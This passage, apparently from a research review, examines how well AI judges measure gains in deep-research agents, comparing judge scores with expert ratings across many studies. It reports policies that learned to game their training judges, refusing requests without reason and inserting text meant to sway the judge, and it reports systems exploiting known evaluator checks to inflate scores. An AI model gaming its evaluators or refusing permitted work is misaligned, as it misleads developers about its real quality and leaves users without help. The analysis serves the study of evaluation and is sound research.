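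The reordering improved the results according to the human assessors, but UMBRELA's grades overstated how good they had become. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.68 to 0.72 with the human ones. UMBRELA also became less reliable at telling which of two systems was better. It disagreed with the human assessors on about 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% after. The correlation between the UMBRELA and human rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems.

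This case is extreme because the systems used the same grades the test then used to score them, whereas an agent in training learns a judge's preferences only approximately. Still, the result shows that a real improvement can be greatly overstated.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, ran a similar test with a system that writes reports with citations. The system, called Crucible, answered 19 report requests. An evaluator based on Llama-3.3-70B checked whether each report contained certain key facts and whether its citations supported its claims. Human assessors had written the list of key facts without help from a language model. Crucible also used Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers gave it increasing knowledge of the evaluation:

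- **The evaluator's general method.** Crucible, designed with this evaluation in mind, scored 16% to 100% higher than comparable systems designed without it. The systems also differ in other ways, so this is the least certain of the results.
- **The evaluator's prompts.** Removing sentences that failed the evaluator's own citation check raised the citation score by 18% to 20%.
- **The list of key facts.** Using this list to plan the reports raised the share of key facts they covered by 44% to 59%.

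With both the prompts and the list, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on all four measures. Dietz and colleagues do not consider this a real achievement. They compared one basic Crucible report with one that used both, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy.

Later results from TREC 2025 also suggest a mixture of real and false gains. In one track, filtering citations with the evaluator's own check raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, human annotators' scores for different versions of the system ranged more widely, from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the automatic scores were too uniformly close to perfect to show which filtered version was better.

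Keeping the criteria secret protects an evaluation only if a model cannot guess them. Crucible produced some of the hidden questions that human assessors had written without having seen them, including one about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay. Criteria written by a language model are probably easier for another model to guess, and many projects use model-written rubrics for both training and testing.

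### A trick that worked on several judges

A different rubric gives no protection if the agent has found a weakness that many judges share. For example, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale had GPT-OSS-120B score about 164,000 examples and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning.

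Policies trained with non-reasoning judges, even the one with 14 billion parameters, eventually received lower scores from GPT-OSS-120B. For policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, those scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A developer who compared only the training judge's scores with GPT-OSS-120B's would have concluded that the latter confirmed the improvement.

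A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked, and its answers were useless. It refused requests for no good reason and added text meant to influence the judge. The researchers read about 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

They then tested this policy on Arena-Hard, which used different questions and had GPT-4.1 compare answers in pairs. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers 89.6% of the time over those of Gemini-2.0-flash. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that no longer helped its users, ranked above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

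The trick worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the score was 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, also learned to manipulate the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

The judges in this experiment were not fully independent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, and the small training judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B. Arena-Hard also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable. The results therefore show that a trick that fools a small judge can also fool the model it learned from and another model from the same developer, but not that it would fool a judge from a different developer. The effect was also smaller for policies based on two Qwen models.

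Imitating the larger judge's reasoning seems to have mattered. The researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it that reasoning. It agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost as well as the imitating judge did (85.1 compared with 85.9 out of 100), yet the policies trained with it got high scores only from their own training judge. A judge that copies a larger model's reasoning may also copy weaknesses that an agent can exploit.

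The judge's original prompt already contained rules against manipulative text, and the researchers added more that described this particular strategy. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still failed to detect the strategy after several attempts.

Using several judges helps only if at least one doesn't reward the trick. In *Judging the Judges*, training on the plain average of several judges' scores gave no better results than training with the best single judge. A more selective method beat every single judge by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. But when all the judges give a high score to an answer that uses a trick, they agree, so this method would keep the answer and reward it.

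## How well judges agree with experts on research reports

People can find a weakness that many AI judges share only by reading the same reports themselves. Researchers therefore have experts assess a sample of finished reports and check how often a judge's verdicts match theirs. These comparisons involve no training, but developers often rely on them to justify trusting a judge's scores.

The studies use three main measures. Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Inter-annotator agreement is the agreement between two people who assess the same reports, which suggests how much agreement to expect from a judge.

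### Experts who agree on about half the pairs

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most detailed comparison. It examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark the institute also built, on which DR Tulu's score rose by 16 points. The benchmark's judge, Gemini-2.5-flash, averages four scores for each report: coverage of expected points, relevance of its paragraphs and two measures of citation quality.

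Four of the five annotators had doctorates and one had a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two annotators read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. The three reports for each question form three pairs, making 600 pairs across the 200 questions.

The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. Both figures are better than they look. Either report could win or the two could tie, so random guessing would score below 50%. Many disagreements were also mild, with one expert seeing a tie where the other saw a winner. When Hwang and colleagues gave credit for these cases, agreement between experts rose to 82.9%. They describe this as half credit, but that could not have raised the figure above 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the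 experts chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

The next table gives Kendall's tau between the judge and the experts. The first two rows compare rankings of systems by average results, and the last row compares verdicts on individual reports.

| Comparison | All verdicts | Verdicts on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
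| Individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Averaging over many questions removes much of the random disagreement, so a judge can rank systems fairly well and still be unreliable about a single report. Agreement on the system ranking depended heavily on Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their own reformatting of the reports made Elicit's harder to read. The perfect score without Elicit is limited evidence of agreement, because the five remaining systems form only ten pairs.

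Changing the judge made little difference to agreement with the experts, which was between 51.5% and 57.1% for alternative judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The judges' overall scores also correlated strongly with one another (0.73 to 0.92).

The experts did not agree with the judge more often when they knew the subject better. Four of them chose 20 benchmark questions near their own fields, and the judge agreed with them on 65.0% of pairs. All five then wrote a total of 25 questions about topics they knew intimately, and agreement was 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. That is plausible, but the two sets used different questions, and with only 60 and 75 pairs, the 8-point gap could easily be chance.

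In a separate test of citations, fifteen researchers checked 80 claims against excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected, so by the researchers' standards it was too generous on about a quarter of the claims. An agent can learn to exploit a consistent error like this during training, just as it can when a judge accepts press releases as field studies.

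### Why the published figures are not on one scale

Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from other benchmarks. These include ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, which the DR Tulu team also used, and OpenScholar, which tests answers drawn from scientific papers. They also include ReportEval, introduced in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), and the benchmark from *DeepResearchGym* (2025).

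| Benchmark | Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| ReportEval | 4 | Not given | 61.1% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | 0.87 (kappa) | 0.72 (kappa) |

Comparing rows does not show which judge is best, because the rows measure agreement differently. The DeepResearchGym figures are Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Its annotators had to pick a winner, and if each of the two reports won about half the time, a kappa of 0.72 would mean about 86% raw agreement. The ScholarQA-CS2 figures count it as a disagreement when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, which lowers them. Agreement also depends on how much the compared systems differ in quality. Comparisons within a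 row are safer, and in four of the five rows with both figures, the judge agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

Agreement is higher on narrower questions. In *DRBench* (2025), four people and a judge decided whether each of 264 statements appeared in a reference list, and they agreed on 91.3%. This task takes much less expertise than deciding which of two reports is better. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), 11 doctoral students in computer science supplied over 300 annotations, and the judge rarely made severe errors.

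### What helps a judge agree with experts

Most training runs ask the judge about separate criteria, so agreement on single criteria matters too. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine experts grade 303 reports from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity agents. Experts with strong backgrounds in science or engineering had written all the criteria. They worked on subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each topic.

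Three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) matched the experts with a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 when they graded each criterion as either met or not met. Allowing partial credit lowered this to 0.53 to 0.57. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since three categories give more room for disagreement than two, but the result is consistent with the Step-DeepResearch team's decision to stop using a middle grade.

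Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the criteria with extra detail and examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts then fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The rewriting probably changed what some criteria meant, so the judge was no longer grading against quite the same criteria as the experts. Training runs that use rubrics written by a language model may have the same problem.

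In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested which instructions bring a judge's scores closer to experts' ratings. Two experts in the relevant field rated each of 45 reports. Five judge models then scored the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions. The table gives the average results for the five judges, with the agreement between experts for comparison.

| What the judge received | Agreement on which report is better | Correlation of scores |
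|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall assessment | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Broad dimensions of quality as well | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 101 detailed criteria as well | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| An expert's notes on the question as well | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| *Two experts compared with each other* | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The 101 criteria, which were the same for every question, added nothing to the broad dimensions. The expert's notes, which listed what a sound report on each question should contain, made the largest difference after the broad dimensions. For the heat-pump question, such notes might include the purchase price.

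With the notes, the judges agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts' scores still correlated more strongly with each other than with the judges' scores. The correlations, in the second column, matter more for measuring a gain, because the size of a gain depends on the scores and not just on their order. Even a judge whose scores correlated perfectly with the experts' could overstate a gain, for example by doubling every difference between reports.

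### Planted faults

Overall preferences do not show which faults a judge misses. To test this, researchers at Yale and IBM planted faults of known types in *Time to REFLECT* (2026). They copied finished reports and records of research agents at work, then had a language model insert one fault into each copy and change nothing else. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise confirmed that each fault was present in the copy and absent from the original. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the copy.

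When judges scored a whole record or report, the highest pass rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in reports. Giving both versions the same score counted as a failure, so rates below 50% do not mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. Ties are still a problem when measuring a training gain, because the score would not change if training introduced that fault.

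Showing the judge only the relevant passage raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reports from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. In practice, nobody knows in advance which passage contains the fault, so a judge would have to check every passage, at greater cost. Some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to spot in the whole text.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates for leading judges, at 75% to 92% on 160 pairs of reports. But the benchmark's correct answers came from other judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which used rubrics. Annotators who had doctorates or were studying for one only removed cases in which they completely disagreed with those answers. The success rates therefore mostly measure agreement between judge models, and provide little evidence of whether an independent expert would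 have chosen the same report.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing judging formats. Judges that scored each report separately did about 25 points worse on pairs than judges that saw both reports together. Their scores clustered around 80 and 85 out of 100, which produced many ties. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts and attributed 63.5% of them to judges using criteria outside the rubric. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, since a judge that penalizes a missing purchase price also goes beyond the heat-pump rubric.

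### A judge that did as well as an expert

The best result for AI judges comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas. An automated system developed the ideas into research reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check its judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Five of them judged each of ten pairs, using the same criteria as GPT-5.5 and without knowing which method had produced each idea.

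The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%. The judge also matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs of reports. Two experts would agree 58% of the time if each independently picked the better report 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge that always picked the better report would then match an individual expert 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the maximum.

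The result is uncertain, because ten pairs give a 95% interval of 54% to 80% for the judge's agreement. The participants also knew the general field but not necessarily each report's topic. Still, all the reports came from the same automated system, so the judge could not succeed just by recognizing a much weaker system. Expert disagreement alone is not a reason to dismiss a judge, and a judge may predict a panel's verdict better than any one of its members does.

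### Why agreement does not validate a training gain

A judge that agrees with experts in any of these studies can still give misleading results about what training achieved, partly because very different systems are easier to rank than similar ones. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at the systems that experts had ranked first and last, the judge agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs. For the two top-ranked systems, the judge agreed with the experts on 43.4% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 55.3%. High agreement on very different systems therefore does not show that a judge can detect a modest change in one agent.

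A judge can rank systems exactly as experts do and still be far off on how much training improved a model. Suppose experts would give a base model 55 points, its trained version 57, and three other systems 40, 70 and 80. A judge gives the same scores except for the trained version, which it gives 65. The rankings are identical, so Kendall's tau is 1, but the gain is 10 points by the judge's scores and 2 by the experts'.

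A judge's agreement with experts may also fall after an agent is trained on its scores. The Gemini judge's leniency about citations did limited harm while no agent was trying to exploit it. An agent rewarded by that judge could learn to attach plausible sources to claims they only partly support, which would make such errors more common. Agreement fell similarly when Dietz and colleagues reordered search results by an evaluator's own grades. To test directly whether agreement has fallen, experts must compare the agent's reports from before and after training.

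Some validations are also too easy to pass. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* adjusted its judge's prompts by hand until the judge's scores on 120 reports closely matched the experts' averages. Because the adjustments were meant to produce this agreement, it is not an independent test of the judge, which would require new reports.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw the judge's score and explanation for each of 254 criteria and marked them as reasonable 97.5% of the time. This figure is not comparable with agreement between independent ratings, because people often accept a plausible explanation for a score they would not have given themselves. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a more demanding design, in which three experts with relevant backgrounds independently score each report from 0 to 100.

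### Correcting judge scores with a small expert sample

Experts can do more than approve or reject a judge. If they rate a random sample of the reports, their ratings can correct the judge's average for all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Applied to a training gain, it works like this:

corrected gain = judge's average gain on the large set + average of (expert gain − judge gain) on the small set

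Suppose a judge scores the base and trained agents' reports on 1,000 questions, and the trained agent's reports average 12 points higher. The judge and experts also score both agents' reports on another 50 questions, chosen at random from the same source. On these 50, the average gain is 11 points by the judge's scores and 5 by the experts', so the judge overstates the gain by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the 12-point gain on the 1,000 questions gives a corrected gain of 6 points.

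The experts' 50 questions alone would have given an estimate of 5 points. The advantage of including the judge is precision. Suppose the gains vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, for judge and experts alike, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the corrected gain is then

√(15²/1,000 + 10²/50) ≈ 1.5

This gives a 95% interval of about 6 ± 2.9 points, compared with 5 ± 4.2 for the experts alone. Without the judge, experts would have to assess about 100 questions to be as precise.

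This works even if the judge is badly biased, because the small set measures the bias. But the judge saves effort only if it tends to find larger gains on the same questions as the experts. The example implies a correlation of 0.78 between the judge's gains and the experts'. If the correlation were 0.4, the interval would widen to ± 4.6 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version of the method gives a weak judge less influence, but at that correlation it would save only about 15% of the expert ratings.

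Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. This is discouraging for evaluating frontier research agents, because the available judges are often no more capable than the agents.

The sample that experts review must include reports from the trained agent, since training may have changed the judge's errors. Reusing old error rates made the comparisons in Li's coding study less accurate. The correction also cannot remove a bias that the experts share with the judge, such as a preference for a confident tone.

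## What people found when they assessed judge-trained research agents

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Meta trained a model to write research plans and had machine-learning experts compare them with plans from the untrained model. The experts preferred the trained model's plans, and they found about as large a gain as outside AI judges reported. But the model wrote its plans without searching, so it was not a full deep-research agent. Much less human evidence exists for agents that search.

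### Research plans from before and after training

For each task, the model, Qwen3-30B, was given a research goal with constraints and had to write a plan of no more than 750 words without looking anything up. One goal was to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. During training, a frozen copy of the original model judged each plan against ten criteria extracted from the paper the goal came from. For the documentation goal, one criterion was that the plan include a rule for when to stop revising. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also passed seven general checks, including whether it was detailed, well justified and efficient.

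The human study covered 100 goals from prominent papers at two leading conferences. Its 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each goal, three experts on the topic compared the two plans, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. The guidelines labeled the plans A and B and did not reveal which model had written them, but they did not mention shuffling the order.

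During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model to do the work. They then hid white-text instructions in the guidelines, such as a request to include an odd phrase, which a chatbot would receive if an annotator pasted the task into it. Ratings secretly written by a language model would have brought back the similarity between training and evaluation judges that a human study is meant to avoid.

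The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of annotations, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. All three experts chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. If each expert had independently picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, those counts would have been about 34 and 3. The experts' disagreements therefore look more like noise in individual judgments than a sign that training made the plans clearly worse for some kinds of goal.

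### The same gain measured by experts and by judges

The experts chose between the two plans and rated them before seeing the rubric, then checked both against its ten criteria. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 applied the same kind of rubric to all 685 machine-learning goals in the test set. The three models also compared the plans directly, with instructions similar to the experts'. The jury figures below are averages over the three models.

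| Measure | Experts | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria satisfied | 73.8% → 79.8% (+6.0) | 25.6% → 31.4% (+5.8) |
| Overall rating out of 10 | 7.31 → 7.89 (+0.58) | 6.66 → 7.46 (+0.80) |
| Preferred the trained model's plan | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The jury's gain on the criteria was 0.2 points smaller than the experts'. The jury accepted only about a third as many of the base model's criteria as the experts did, but it was similarly strict with the trained model's, so most of the difference cancels out in the gain.

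Measured as a percentage of the starting score, the jury's gain was almost three times the experts' (22.6% against 8.1%). The only reason is that the jury started from a much lower score, so the difference is not evidence that the jury exaggerated the improvement. The paper's headline range of 12% to 22% does not describe the tasks that the experts judged, because it covers three fields, with machine learning at the top, medicine at about 14% and a mix of other sciences at about 12%.

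The experts measured a gain of 6.0 points and the jury measured 5.8, but the experts' estimate is imprecise. If the errors in the experts' two averages are independent, the 95% interval around it runs from about 2 to 10 points. If the true gain were 2 points, the jury would have overstated it by almost 4.

The jury also scored more goals than the experts did. The paper's agreement figures allow an estimate of the jury's gain on the experts' 100 goals alone. For each judge, they give the share r of expert-approved criteria that the judge also accepted, and the share f of expert-rejected criteria that it accepted anyway. If a majority of experts approved a share h of all the criteria, then

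judge score = h × r + (1 − h) × f

The figures imply that h was about 0.78 for the base model and 0.84 for the trained one. Claude's score, for example, would have been about 25% before training (0.78 × 0.312 + 0.22 × 0.023) and about 29% afterwards (0.84 × 0.341 + 0.16 × 0.038). The estimated gains are 7.7 points for GPT-5, 4.5 for Claude and −0.5 for Gemini, an average of 3.9. On these goals, the jury seems to have slightly understated the gain that the experts found, though the spread between the three models shows that the estimate is noisy.

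The formula also shows that two effects partly offset each other. If r and f had stayed at their base-model values, the judges would have measured the experts' 6-point gain as only about 2 points, because they rejected most of what the experts approved. The other 2 points came from judges accepting criteria more often for the trained model than for the base model when the expert verdict was the same. GPT-5, for instance, accepted 22.1% of the expert-approved criteria for the base model and 29.3% for the trained model.

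Some of that change may be real improvement that the experts' yes-or-no ratings could not capture. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, and the trained model may have addressed it more fully. Some of the change may also be a bias towards the trained model's style. A small gap between the gains reported by the judge and by the experts does not rule out such a bias, because shrinkage can hide it, as it partly did in Li's coding study.

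The experts also used the rubric when they checked the criteria, so they could not find omissions from the rubric this way. Their preferences and overall ratings are a better test for such omissions because the experts gave them before seeing the rubric. They rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

This preference for the trained model contrasts with Scale AI's medical experiment, in which judges without the rubric preferred the base model. Length is one likely reason, since Scale AI's trained model wrote answers nearly three times as long as before, while the Meta researchers penalized any plan over 750 words. Their general checks on detail, flaws and cost may also have helped. Claude gave a smaller model a score of 29.7 when it was trained with those checks and 19.8 when it was trained without them.

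### Why a win rate cannot be subtracted from a score

It makes no sense to subtract the jury's 5.8-point gain from the experts' 70% win rate, or from the 20 points by which that rate exceeds an even split, because a win rate measures how often one plan beats another and a score difference measures by how much. A trained model whose plans were always 1 point better would have a win rate of 100%. If its plans were 11 points better for half the goals and 9 points worse for the rest, the average gain would still be 1 point, but the win rate would be 50%.

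If the differences are normally distributed and there are no ties, the two measures are related by

win rate = Φ(average difference / standard deviation of the differences)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A win rate of 70.0% corresponds to an average difference of 0.52 standard deviations. The experts' average difference was 0.58 rating points, so their differences had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The jury's win rate of 64.7% corresponds to 0.38 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

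This calculation is rough because it pools three judges that disagreed with one another. But it explains how the jury could report a larger rise in ratings than the experts did and still choose the trained model's plans less often. The jury's ratings varied more from one pair of plans to the next, and noisy judgments push a win rate towards 50% even when the average difference stays the same.

A fair comparison uses the same measure, and ideally the same outputs, for judges and experts. The jury's win rate was about 5 percentage points lower than the experts', but its gain in overall rating was 0.22 points, or 38%, larger. Neither difference is firm evidence of a gap, because the jury's win rate is at the edge of the experts' margin of error and its rating gain is within the experts' range of about 0.3 to 0.9.

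The judges' results differed by more than either gap. Gemini chose the trained model's plans 80.0% of the time, GPT-5 62.2% and Claude 51.8%. A developer using only Claude would have found almost no improvement in direct comparisons, while one using only Gemini would have found more than the experts did.

None of the judges reliably matched the experts on individual goals. GPT-5 agreed with the expert majority most often, on 75.3% of goals, but the paper's figures imply that the majority favoured the trained model on about 74%. Always picking the trained model would therefore have done almost as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44 for GPT-5, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. The jury's average gain was close to the experts' because many of the judges' errors offset one another across goals.

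### What the training judge missed

The paper shows the training judge's own scores only as a curve, so readers can't calculate how far they exceeded the experts' scores. It also compares them with scores from Claude, which was not used to compute the reward. Both scores rose together until about step 120. After that, the training judge's score kept rising and Claude's didn't keep up. Plans from late in training contained more unnecessary detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the training judge's scores.

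The researchers had experts assess the model from step 100, before the scores diverged. The expert study therefore shows what training achieved when an outside judge helped decide when to stop, but not how experts would have rated the plans if the researchers had trusted the training judge and continued. In their other reinforcement-learning runs, the checkpoint that Claude scored highest came between steps 100 and 200.

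Choosing the checkpoint this way also makes the jury slightly less independent, since Claude was one of its three members. Claude had also filtered the rubrics. On the full test set, the scores Claude gave rose by 7.0 points, compared with 5.3 for Gemini and 5.1 for GPT-5. Without Claude, the gain measured by the jury would fall from 5.8 to 5.2 points, still close to the experts' 6.0.

The experts' answers to more specific questions confirm one error in the reward. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan on each question.

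| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better research results? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less complexity? | 36.4% |

The training judge gave the plans higher efficiency scores as training went on, but Claude gave them lower ones, and the experts also found more unnecessary complexity in the trained model's plans. The training judge's rising efficiency scores would therefore have been misleading even while the plans were improving overall. A rubric score that combines several qualities can hide this kind of decline, as Scale AI's medical rubrics hid a fall in accuracy.

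### Does the result extend beyond machine learning?

The experts assessed only machine-learning plans, although the researchers also trained models on medical goals and on goals from a mix of sciences. The jury's rubric scores for those models rose by 5.4 and 3.2 points, respectively, in their own fields. In direct comparisons, however, the three judges preferred the trained model's plans an average of 52.8% of the time in medicine and 50.0% in the mixed sciences, and Claude chose them less than 30% of the time in both.

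The human study covered only machine learning, the field where the judges' direct comparisons most favoured the trained models. Experts might still prefer the trained models in medicine and the mixed sciences, since Claude's preferences matched the experts' poorly in machine learning. But without a human comparison in those two fields, the only evidence of gains there comes from rubric scores, which the judges' overall preferences barely support.

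### Two judge-trained agents compared with each other

The agent described in *DEEPRUBRIC* does search and write cited reports. Like DR Tulu, it started from Qwen3-8B. Its developers work out what a report should contain before they write the question. They break a broad topic into smaller questions, collect documents that answer them, and turn selected answers into a rubric and a matching question. This makes the rubric less likely to include requirements that aren't in the question or to miss ones that are.

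Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judged the reports during training. The three benchmarks used judges from other developers, and training used none of the benchmarks' questions or criteria. The DR Tulu scores below come from a version trained for 1,900 steps.

| Benchmark and its judge | Base model with search | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (Gemini-2.5-flash) | 57.2 | 79.5 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
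| ResearchQA (GPT-4.1-mini) | 46.3 | 64.8 | 75.2 | 74.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench (Gemini-2.5-pro) | 18.2 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| **Average** | 40.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 68.2 |

The agent gained 20.2 points from imitating 200 worked examples by GPT-5.1 and another 7.5 from reinforcement learning against the judge, for a total of 27.7. Only those 7.5 points might come from the agent learning to exploit its training judge.

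Training and testing are well separated, but not completely. GPT-5.1 also revised more than 90% of the training questions and rubrics, and the ResearchQA judge comes from the same model family. When the developers used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the revisions instead, the agent scored 76.0 on ResearchQA after 75 steps, compared with 74.2 using GPT-5.1's revisions, so GPT-5.1's revisions do not seem to have given the agent an advantage with a GPT judge. DR Tulu had a closer link to ResearchQA because GPT-4.1-mini was its training judge, but it scored 0.9 points lower on that benchmark.

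The gains under these outside judges stopped after about one pass through the training questions. Doubling the training to 285 steps on the same questions changed the average from 68.3 to 68.1, whereas training for 280 steps on twice as many questions raised it to 69.4. In the Meta experiment, the training judge's scores also diverged from Claude's soon after the first pass, assuming each step used 64 goals. Repeating questions may make it easier for a model to exploit the judge's mistakes about them, but two experiments are too few to establish this.

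To check the results without an AI judge, the developers sampled 30 questions and had three people with research experience compare their agent's report on each question with DR Tulu's. The evaluators did not know which agent had written which report, and each agent's report came first equally often. The majority vote decided each comparison.

| Question | Wins | Ties | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
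| Factual and evidential support | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 | 0.48 |
| Overall preference | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0.50 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which leaves out ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If the agents were equally good at supporting their claims, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur in about one of every seven or eight such studies. With each tie counted as half a win, the overall preference for the new agent was 57% (95% interval about 42% to 71%). The developers treat the comparison as a check on the direction of the result, not its size.

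The advantage in factual support is consistent with how the agent was trained. The developers planted three to five false claims in copies of 750 of its reports and had a judge score both versions. The judge made 46 errors with the new rubrics and 99 with rubrics that a model had written from the question and search results, where an error means scoring the altered copy higher and a tie counts as half an error. A judge that detects more false claims gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid them. But the planted claims were simple changes to names, dates and negations, which are easier to detect than a source that only partly supports a claim.

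The study had people compare DR Tulu with this rival, but it did not test DR Tulu's reported gain over its own base model. Even a decisive win would not have shown how much either agent had improved. If training had inflated both agents' benchmark scores by 5 points, their averages would still be almost equal and people would still find their reports similar, so the comparison could not reveal the inflation. The evaluators were also not matched experts, so they could have missed some errors.

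### How many comparisons a firm result would need

The number of pairs needed depends on how lopsided the true preference is and how often people call a tie. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the approximate formula is

pairs = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]² / t

Here p is the share of decided pairs that the better agent wins, and t is the share of pairs that are not ties. For factual support, p was 15/22 and t was 22/30, so a study would need about 80 pairs. It would need about 260 for citation quality and about 290 for overall preference. These numbers assume the margins in the small study were correct. If the agents are closer in quality than those margins indicate, even 290 pairs would be too few.

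If three people each spent 45 minutes on every pair, as in the Meta study, 80 pairs would take 180 hours of work and 290 pairs about 650. Comparing a trained agent with its own base model would usually require fewer pairs because the difference should be larger. If the true preference for the trained agent were 70%, with no ties, about 47 pairs would be enough. This comparison would also test the reported gain directly.

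Measuring how much a judge's scores overstate the gain is harder than showing that people noticed an improvement. The Meta study, which used 100 goals and three experts for each, found a 6-point gain with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 370 goals and more than 800 hours of expert time. Using a smaller expert sample to correct the judge's scores might reduce the expert time needed.

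### Gains that only AI judges have measured

Other recent projects report improvements without having people compare the trained agent's reports with the base model's. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to write reports and to choose the criteria for judging them. Every five steps, GPT-5.2 adjusted which criteria the model could use, based on the model's recent performance. GPT-5.2 also graded the finished agents on both test benchmarks, so it measured the results of training it had influenced. The main experiments include no human raters.

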